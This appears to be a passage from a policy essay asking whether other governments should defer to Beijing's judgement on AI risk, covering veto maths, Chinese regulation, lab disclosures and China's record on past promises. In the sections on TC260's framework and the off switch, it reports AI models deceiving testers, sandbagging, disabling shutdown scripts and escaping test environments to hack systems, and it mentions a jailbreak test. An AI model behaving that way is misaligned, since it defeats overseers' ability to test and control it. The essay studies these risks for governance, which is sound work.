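Letting Beijing decide for everyone would reduce the danger from 41% to 10%, but so would letting any one of the other four decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides. The rule removes the curse because it leaves only one decider, but they note that it offers no protection if that person has poor or biased judgement. The curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements or require everyone's consent, but it doesn't give any particular government a claim to authority.

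A mutual veto blocks 41% of good projects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same curse, in which the most pessimistic actor decides for everybody. If harmful and good projects are equally common, a mutual veto is better than a majority vote, on the figures above, only when allowing a harmful project is at least about 47 times as bad as blocking a good one. A training run that might lead to loss of control could easily meet that standard. A mutual veto over every new model, however, would also cover projects that fall far short of it, such as a slightly better translation system, and would needlessly block many good ones.

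If only the United States and China are deciding, a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement. With the same 10% error rates, giving each government a veto would let through 1% of harmful projects and block 19% of good ones. If one government decided for both, both figures would be 10%. The veto is therefore better than putting either government in charge whenever approving a harmful project is worse than blocking a good one.

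These calculations overstate the benefits of every kind of joint decision because they assume independent mistakes. If all five actors read the same research and have the same blind spot, five approvals provide little more assurance than one. The calculations also assume good faith. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have sometimes vetoed resolutions for reasons of national interest, and Beijing could likewise veto an American training run just to catch up. Washington could then block the next Chinese run, so neither could gain much from such vetoes, but the two could end up blocking nearly everything.

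Actors can also correct for the curse without giving anyone a veto. In one of the paper's examples, two actors should each proceed only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54, on a scale where the typical error in an estimate is 1. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. A lab that knew several others were considering the same release could raise its threshold similarly, though a lab in a hurry might not.

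*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also objects that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too obedient for other reasons. Neither reply fully answers the Ellsberg example, but it is mainly a reason not to let anyone veto a warning. An engineer who reveals a near-accident at a Chinese or American lab also acts alone, and a rule that silenced such people would make later decisions worse.

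One can also accept a joint decision without agreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this form of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". A government could obey a veto while publishing its reasons for thinking the veto mistaken, and those reasons might change the next vote.

### Questions for evidence

The model does not give a value of s² for Beijing. That value depends on whether Chinese evaluators can detect dangerous abilities in an AI model and whether officials act on what they find. A complacent government would be a poor adviser even if it wanted only safety.

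Even if Beijing understood the danger perfectly, it could describe it misleadingly. In the model, the sender gives up nothing by sending a message, which is why the listener can trust so few of them. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture contrasts these messages with actions that require a sacrifice, such as going to college to show an employer one's ability. Beijing would be making such a sacrifice if it imposed on Chinese labs the limits it recommended to others, and kept to them when they hurt. Its record on earlier promises is evidence of whether it would.

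The listener in the model also cannot check what it hears. If foreign inspectors could test a Chinese lab's models and count its chips, the Chinese government would find it harder to exaggerate or hide a danger, and other countries would have less need to estimate its bias.

Finally, the model leaves out strategic effects. It assumes one listener and a danger that is fixed before anyone speaks. With AI, the danger depends partly on who follows the advice. If an accurate, unbiased warning led American labs to stop while Chinese labs carried on, the next system might come from whichever lab was least careful.

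## How well Beijing judges AI risk

Deferring to Beijing makes sense only if Beijing estimates danger well. Nobody can quantify its typical error (s² in the last section), but there is evidence of what Chinese officials worry about, what their rules test for, and what Chinese labs do before releasing a model.

### Scientists and officials

The most alarming Chinese statements about AI come from scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists them alongside statements by officials. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a UN Security Council briefing in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in both the short and long term. In April 2026 he said on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has warned that large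 models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough.

Chinese officials describe AI risk in milder terms. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries could lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that everyone ignores. In 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, compared AI to a runaway wild horse and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Xi agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

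These statements are more than routine diplomacy, and Ding's remark describes the problem fairly. But Zhang asks for a stop button, whereas Zeng doubts anyone knows how to build one that would work on a superintelligence. None of the officials in the collection goes as far as Zeng. Someone who quotes him to show what "China" thinks attributes to the government a view it hasn't expressed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, chose the quotations in this collection to show that China is willing to coordinate. Its interpretation of them has become slightly more careful. In the July edition, MIRI introduced Xi's remark about forestalling loss of control as a warning that AI could escape human control. The October edition includes the remark without that interpretation.

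A statement that MIRI didn't select gives a better idea of official priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he began with political security. He worried about hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and about a convincing fake of a senior leader setting off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing AI development.

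Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the main Chinese debate over AI is about control versus speed, while Americans debate safety versus speed. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), mostly favour control. The economic planning agency and the industry ministry want speed, and the government's "AI+" programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and 90% by 2030. She admits that the camps overlap. For instance, the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the committee that writes China's AI safety framework.

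The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". A minister who promises more *anquan* might be worried about an AI system that resists shutdown, a data leak or a protest.

Some people inside the Chinese system think mainly about the first of these. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou Bowen directs, has written a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. It draws on the lab's "AI-45° Law", the idea that capability and safety should rise together, like a diagonal line on a graph of one against the other. This is more a principle than a law, since nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale. But a lab that took it seriously would have to stop making a model more capable if its safety had fallen behind, which is a more definite commitment than any in Xi's speeches.

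Lee thinks this group has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The little public evidence on how officials rank risks supports her. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but made it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That judgement is defensible, but it leaves out how severe the harm would be. A small chance of an irreversible disaster can deserve more attention than a large chance of a minor harm. The ranking also predates the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, so the think tank may have changed its mind.

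### How a chatbot gets approved

China's approval process is better evidence of its priorities than speeches are, because companies have to spend money on it. The basic rules date from 2023 and apply to public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any chatbot. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare the safety assessment that regulators demand.

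Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
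4. It tests refusals separately. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should.
5. It files the results with the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them on to the national office. Officials can put their own questions to the model before they approve it.

The standard lists 31 risks that the questions must cover. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism and obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing, seven concern individual rights such as privacy, and two concern unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Only a few of the 31 risks are narrowly political, and much of the rest would look familiar to an EU regulator.

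None of the 31, however, is a model's ability to avoid being switched off, or to help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. A tester could put a question about explosives under terrorism, but the standard doesn't require testers to measure how much the model's answer would help a competent terrorist. Its pass marks would also be unsuited to such dangers, because a model can pass with one unacceptable answer in ten. That failure rate would be embarrassing on questions about Chinese history, but catastrophic if the failures were working recipes for smallpox.

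The standard limits refusals, so a company can't make a model politically safe by having it decline every question about China. The model must answer questions about subjects such as the country's political system, history and culture. Beijing therefore wants models to give answers it approves of, as well as to avoid forbidden ones. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites tests of major Chinese models that found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi himself, so the approval process seems to achieve what its designers wanted.

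China's 2023 rules require approval only for services offered to the public, so a lab that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, perhaps to help build the next one, does not need it. An AI system that tried to escape could do so long before the approval process began.

Other Chinese tests come closer to the dangers that worry Zeng. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls this the benchmark's most thorough overhaul so far, with new tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. These are the right subjects, but a benchmark only scores a model, and someone else has to decide which scores are too dangerous to allow. In July the authorities began work on another benchmark.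 *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what it would address.

### What the 2026 framework adds

On 14 September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings about AI as fearmongering. The same day, a Chinese standards committee published a list of AI risks that included several he had warned about.

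TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, drafted the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five governing principles. In the preface, TC260 describes AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate and asks whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control.

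The list of risks is specific. A model trying to complete a task may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around its safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The committee mentions industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. A separate entry covers agents that decide on their own to launch a cyberattack in pursuit of a legitimate goal. These passages draw on the technical literature and treat the risks as real.

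The framework has improved quickly. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the first version, in 2024, focused on flaws in AI systems and on their applications. The second added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and the third focuses on agents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credited the second version with recognising that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but found the remedy unsatisfying, since it was only that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread from open models. In the third version, TC260 is franker about the difficulty, noting that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its maker cannot then repair every copy.

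There are three reasons not to give this document too much weight. It isn't binding, although Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. It also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" before it mentions preventing risk, and a company could quote that line to a regulator who wanted to delay a release. Finally, the committee lists American export controls as a safety risk, on the grounds that they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It's hard to see how a chip shortage belongs among the dangers of AI, though it is a real problem for a Chinese lab, and including it means that even a technical list contains some of Beijing's bargaining position.

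The committee credits the shutdown and deception cases in the list to industry reports, and the hacking case closely resembles the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei. If Beijing has learned about loss of control mainly from what American labs publish, Kenya would gain little by hearing the same evidence from Beijing. Chinese evidence about Chinese models would be more useful, because nobody else is in a good position to supply it.

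### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The obvious body to supply such evidence is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), set up in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and the Tsinghua University governance scholar Xue Lan, who have all expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly.

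These experts are highly regarded, and the case for trusting Chinese approvals would be much stronger if they decided which Chinese models were safe to release. But CnAISDA is not a regulator. It links existing research institutions and represents them abroad. The company in Hangzhou needs approval from the CAC, not from Yao, to launch its chatbot. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, similarly concluded that CnAISDA brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to turning ambition into influence.

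Like CnAISDA, safety institutes in other countries often lack the power to block a model's release. An institute without this power can still be useful if it tests models and publishes the results. Published results would also let foreigners compare CnAISDA's judgement with their own, and after enough of them the Kenyan or Brazilian government could judge for itself how accurate CnAISDA is.

Chinese research on AI safety is growing. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, and it isn't clear how much money reaches independent researchers.

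### What the labs disclose

Until recently, Chinese companies published very little about the safety of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

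These numbers probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The 857 models must include many that are small, old or minor variants of others, and few people would expect a safety report for each. Companies may also test without publishing the results. Lee mentions reports that DeepSeek does this for frontier risks. But unpublished tests give an outsider little more reason to trust Chinese judgement than no tests would. SemiAnalysis also did not count American releases in the same way, so its figures can't be used to compare the two countries.

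The direct comparisons of Chinese and American models are all about a year old or older. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreaking technique. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a government competing with China, and DeepSeek has since replaced the model. Even so, bias in the choice of tests is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

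Three months later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published grades from a panel of experts who had reviewed the companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Zhipu received a D, as did two American companies, xAI and Meta, and Alibaba received a D−. On these grades, the large gap was between three American companies and all the others, which counts against the view that being American makes a lab careful.

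Chinese companies changed their behaviour noticeably in the second half of 2026. In August Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from 1 December, lists several other examples:

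- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Tencent's approach suits open-weight models. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. Users who download a model can often train it to stop refusing, but they can't as easily restore knowledge it never had. Zhipu said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems run outside the model, so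 once the weights were public, which they were by 22 October, anyone running a private copy could leave them out. The two-month delay may have given defenders time to prepare, but releasing the weights in October was as irreversible as it would have been in August.

Even Tencent did not have everything ready when it launched Hy4 on 4 November, and it promised the weights and safety documents "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). This is a minor complaint, since Tencent, unlike a company that publishes nothing, has now given critics 81 pages to find fault with.

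It is unclear how much credit Beijing should get for this. Thorbecke sees pressure from the debate abroad and increasingly at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If so, they will work hardest on whatever regulators check, which is currently mostly content. Lee thinks a Chinese developer has more to fear from a politically sensitive answer than from crossing a future capability threshold. A new law that required tests for deception could therefore change the labs' behaviour quickly.

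Some people the Asia Society's team spoke to in Shanghai also argued that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe, because a lab short of compute has less to use for testing. The controls could plausibly reduce safety slightly in this way, but labs choose how to divide their compute and might not use extra chips for safety.

### Confidence in the off switch

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and distinctly Western to many in China. It also suggested that Beijing could simply shut down a rogue AI. That suggestion deserves a more serious answer than it usually gets, because the Chinese state is unusually good at shutting things down. It controls the telephone networks, can order companies to close a service within hours, and faces few courts or newspapers that could challenge it. If an AI system began to spread through Chinese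 data centres and someone noticed on the first day, Beijing might well respond faster than Washington.

The plan works only if someone notices the problem. TC260's own list includes models that deceive their testers and disable the scripts for shutting them down, and such behavior would be hard to detect. The plan also covers only China. If a copy of an open Chinese model started to misbehave on a rented server in Frankfurt, a blackout in Beijing would not stop it. A national off switch is least useful for models whose developers have released the weights.

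Chinese developers also argue the opposite, promoting open models partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence, as The Straits Times notes. They are right that security teams can do this, and TC260 fairly points out that outsiders find closed models hard to audit. But being able to find flaws in a model doesn't mean anyone could recall a dangerous copy.

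Beijing's confidence and its preparations may come from different offices. The people who drafted the list of risks seem worried, the diplomats who answered Amodei did not sound worried, and the planners who set adoption targets have other priorities. Most governments are divided in this way. In Washington, too, some officials test models for dangerous abilities while the president promises to leave AI exactly where it is. But this division is a practical problem for a country considering deferring to Beijing, because Beijing's judgement will depend on which office prevails at the time.

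### Judgement without critics

A government with weak critics can stay wrong for longer. Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that China's AI debate is quiet because the state controls it, and that foreigners shouldn't mistake the quiet for consent. In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Some of that optimism is surely sincere, because many people find AI tools cheap and useful. But the respondents live in a country where censors have removed articles that questioned the official line on AI, including some that warned that China could become an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world.

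Wang's clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a national digital identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. The government also barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Wang thinks Chinese founders have learned from such cases to build products and leave the big questions to the state.

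Beijing still hears some complaints. People can discuss scams and job losses, and Wang acknowledges that officials move quickly against some products, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. Nobody has silenced scientists such as Zeng, who say more frightening things about superintelligence than most American officials do.

Judging by Miller's list of forbidden topics, people mainly keep quiet about criticisms of the state, such as a claim that the 90% adoption target was reckless. Most independent groups that might take up such a complaint no longer exist, because the government has spent years closing them and imprisoning human rights lawyers. Beijing therefore probably knows least about the risks it creates itself.

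A country that defers would inherit this gap. Wang similarly warns that, in negotiations, Washington should not treat Beijing's stated priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns. Deference makes the problem worse, because a negotiator can at least raise a subject that the other side has left out.

American critics don't guarantee good policy either. The United States has lawsuits, newspapers, unions and worried employees, yet its president still opposes most AI regulation. But the critics do provide information, and foreigners know a great deal about American labs' mistakes because the people involved keep describing them in public.

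### Content, misuse and loss of control

Chinese regulators have clear goals for controlling content and several years of practice at achieving them, but most countries have different goals. Kenya could still borrow particular pieces, such as labels on synthetic video or the rules on emotionally manipulative chatbots, without taking the keyword list. It could also watch how Chinese courts assign blame. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that, under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider can be liable for harm from its chatbot only if there is also fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers have a greater duty of care when an AI system is more autonomous, which is a sensible principle unrelated to socialism.

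Chinese judgement about misuse was poor until recently and is improving fast. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. China's arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways AI might help people make weapons or attack networks. Since then, Moonshot and Tencent have reduced their models' hacking capabilities, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on AI cyber tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal covers 23 technologies and would prohibit generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities.

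That proposal is the best sign so far that Beijing will restrict its own companies over a danger to other people. It is only a proposal, though, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says in a headline that it is not the end of open weights. Even so, a foreign government has most reason to take Chinese advice seriously on misuse. The Asia Society's team expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Chinese authorities, but saw more promise in joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI. A foreign government would have good reason to act on a warning from Beijing that a certain model could help them, but would need to see the test results before relying on an assurance that it couldn't.

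Chinese understanding of loss-of-control risk is well ahead of Chinese practice. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that evaluates frontier models, found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University then tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients for loss of control were already present and measurable, as Thorbecke reports.

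Chinese researchers can measure the danger of people losing control of AI, and a committee that answers to the internet regulator has described it accurately. But no Chinese regulation yet requires developers to stop because of such a measurement. If Beijing assured Kenya that people would keep control of a new Chinese model, Kenya's officials would want to know which test the model had passed, and Chinese law does not currently require one.

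## Whether China keeps its commitments on technology

A country that can't test a Chinese model itself has to decide how far to trust what Beijing says about it. Beijing's record on technology promises is mixed. In 2015 it promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. It cut back for a few years and then, according to Washington and several allies, started again. It shut down illegal producers of an ozone-destroying gas after foreigners measured the gas in the air. It was slow to share what it knew about COVID-19. These cases are useful because each involved a fairly clear promise and some evidence that didn't come from Beijing.

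### Commercial cyber-theft

At a press conference with Xi in September 2015, Obama announced that the two governments had agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists the accompanying terms, which included timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and a high-level dialogue. Both leaders tacitly accepted that spying for national security would continue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The word "knowingly" also meant that Beijing could always say it hadn't known about a theft.

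Xi made this promise under pressure. The United States had indicted Chinese military officers for economic espionage in 2014, and by August 2015 it was reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen technology.

Theft did fall. In 2016 the American cybersecurity firm FireEye reported that the Chinese groups it tracked were breaking into far fewer networks than in 2013. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may have done more to reduce theft. Some of the hacking may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch.

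In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men it linked to that ministry with breaking into companies that manage other firms' networks, and said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. Britain and several other allies made similar accusations. China denied the accusations. Most of the evidence came from American companies and intelligence agencies, which are not neutral, but hackers leave traces on their victims' machines, and the victims were in many countries.

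By then Washington had already imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, so the threat of economic punishment may have become less effective. That threat is probably even weaker today. After a 2026 summit with Xi, Trump made comments that seemed to equate Chinese and American conduct in cyberspace, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

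### A banned gas over eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required China to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. China ended nearly all of its legal production in 2007, but emissions of the gas began to rise again in 2013.

In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise in CFC emissions to China without needing Beijing's permission. They combined air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with simulations of how weather carries pollution to the two stations. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase coming from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. Within China, the stations can detect emissions only from the east, where about 35%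 of the population lives.

The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and The New York Times had already pointed to Chinese foam makers, and that the authorities had closed some illegal plants. By 2019, annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–17 level, to about 5,000 tonnes, no higher than before the rise.

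This is the most encouraging of the cases, although exposure may not explain all of the improvement. Emissions of two related gases began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, so production was probably already declining in 2017 and 2018, but the first scientific report of the global rise appeared only in May 2018. The illegal production may also have added up to 112,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in eastern China, much of it in foam that will leak slowly for years.

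### The first weeks of COVID-19

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, China was bound by the International Health Regulations, an agreement among members of the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the spread of SARS. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. It must then keep supplying timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including laboratory results.

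On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an internal warning about unexplained pneumonia, and the warning leaked online. The next day the commission announced 27 cases, and the WHO's office in China learned of them from that public statement. The WHO asked for details on 1 January 2020 and received them on 3 January. Whether this broke the 24-hour rule is debatable, because the 24 hours start only when a government has made its assessment.

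The later delays are harder to defend. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by the first days of January, but it was not made public until 11 January, when a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the following day. They did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. In the meantime, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned his colleagues.

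Outsiders learned about the delays from leaks, from Chinese journalists and scientists, and from recordings of internal WHO meetings obtained by the Associated Press. Beijing insisted that it had been open throughout. In 2021 it rejected a WHO plan to audit Wuhan's laboratories as part of further research into the virus's origins. In 2025 a WHO advisory group said that China still had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients.

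China did report COVID-19 much faster than it had reported SARS, and doctors were unsure what they were seeing. But this is the closest precedent for reporting an AI accident, because a government would again have to give other countries bad news about itself quickly, before it knew how bad the news was.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI counts the agreement among China's promising signals, but nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they are keeping it. It provides for no inspections or exchange of data and does not define control. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. If an AI system gave a general a false warning of incoming missiles, humans would still make that decision, but the warning could lead them to start a war.

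The promise also required Beijing to give up little. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that Beijing first gave the subject "a cold shoulder", then changed its position partly because it saw little downside. No leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval, and Xi, who guards his control of the armed forces closely, may want it less than most. China is probably keeping this promise, but it probably would have done the same without one, so the case provides very little evidence about Beijing's reliability.

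Later agreements have the same weakness. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to establish an AI dialogue between their governments, which was expected to end a two-year freeze in such talks (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. As Bessent described it, the agreement would allow an officer to approve a list of targets every ten seconds.

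### What Chinese AI companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up risk-management teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. Some of the wording is identical, but the Seoul signatories also promised to define which dangers they would not accept and to say what they would do if a model approached those limits. The Chinese text doesn't focus on such limits, so a company could release almost any model and still keep most of its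 promises.

Singer still sees a reason to take the text seriously, because a think tank under the industry ministry announced it and the alliance's earlier voluntary pledges became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect this text to lead to binding rules too have some reason to prepare for them.

The think tank's January 2026 report on AI safety governance counts 22 signatories. It says that 18 companies had published accounts of their practices in July 2025, covering matters such as team structure, testing methods and emergency plans. By that count most signatories have published something, but not much. The 18 companies listed 43 practices in total, about 2.4 each, while the commitments cover six areas.

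Nobody appears to have checked whether the 43 descriptions are true. When the think tank and its partners issued an expanded version of the commitments in July 2025, they promised to implement it through disclosure and testing, according to Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site. Six months later, the think tank still described such testing as future work. Its own public safety benchmark also narrowed for a time. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the first version, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power, but an update a year later reported only on hallucinations. The January 2026 report describes a 2025 update that broadened the benchmark's framework again.

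Elmgren and colleagues thought it notable that DeepSeek was missing from the expanded version. That may be unfair to DeepSeek, which had just disclosed its practices under the first version. The new text may also have been more of a work plan than something companies had already been asked to sign.

Chinese companies have done worse on the stricter promise. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Signatories must publish a safety framework that covers when they might decide not to deploy a model. Elmgren and colleagues found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, though neither had signed at Seoul. The index's reviewers, who included Yi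 Zeng, called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity". Tencent's 81-page report on Hy4 in November is far more specific than anything in the 2025 disclosures, so the companies may be starting to do better.

### Why some promises held

Four things might explain why China keeps some promises better than others: how much it has to give up to keep them, whether outsiders would notice a breach, whether the central government or someone below it has to comply, and how much a breach would embarrass the leadership.

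| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Would outsiders notice a breach? | Who had to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial cyber-theft | High | Often, but late | Central agencies | Theft fell, then resumed |
| No CFC-11 production | Low for Beijing, higher for foam makers | Yes, from abroad | Private factories | Broken, then largely repaired |
| Prompt outbreak reports | High at first | Only through leaks | Local and central officials | Partly kept, late |
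| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very low | No | Central leadership | Unknown, probably kept |
| Companies' 2024 safety commitments | Low | Rarely | Companies | Partly kept, unchecked |

Detection seems to matter, but it isn't enough to ensure compliance. American investigators could see much of the hacking, and it resumed anyway because the stolen technology was valuable. CFC-11 was also easy to detect, but in that case Beijing had little to gain by protecting a few foam makers.

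People who trust Beijing sometimes blame broken promises on local officials and expect the central government to correct them. This explanation fits the foam factories well but COVID-19 only in part, because Wuhan's officials were slow, but the national government also held back information and later refused the laboratory audits. If the American charges are right, it doesn't fit the hacking at all, because the Ministry of State Security is a central agency.

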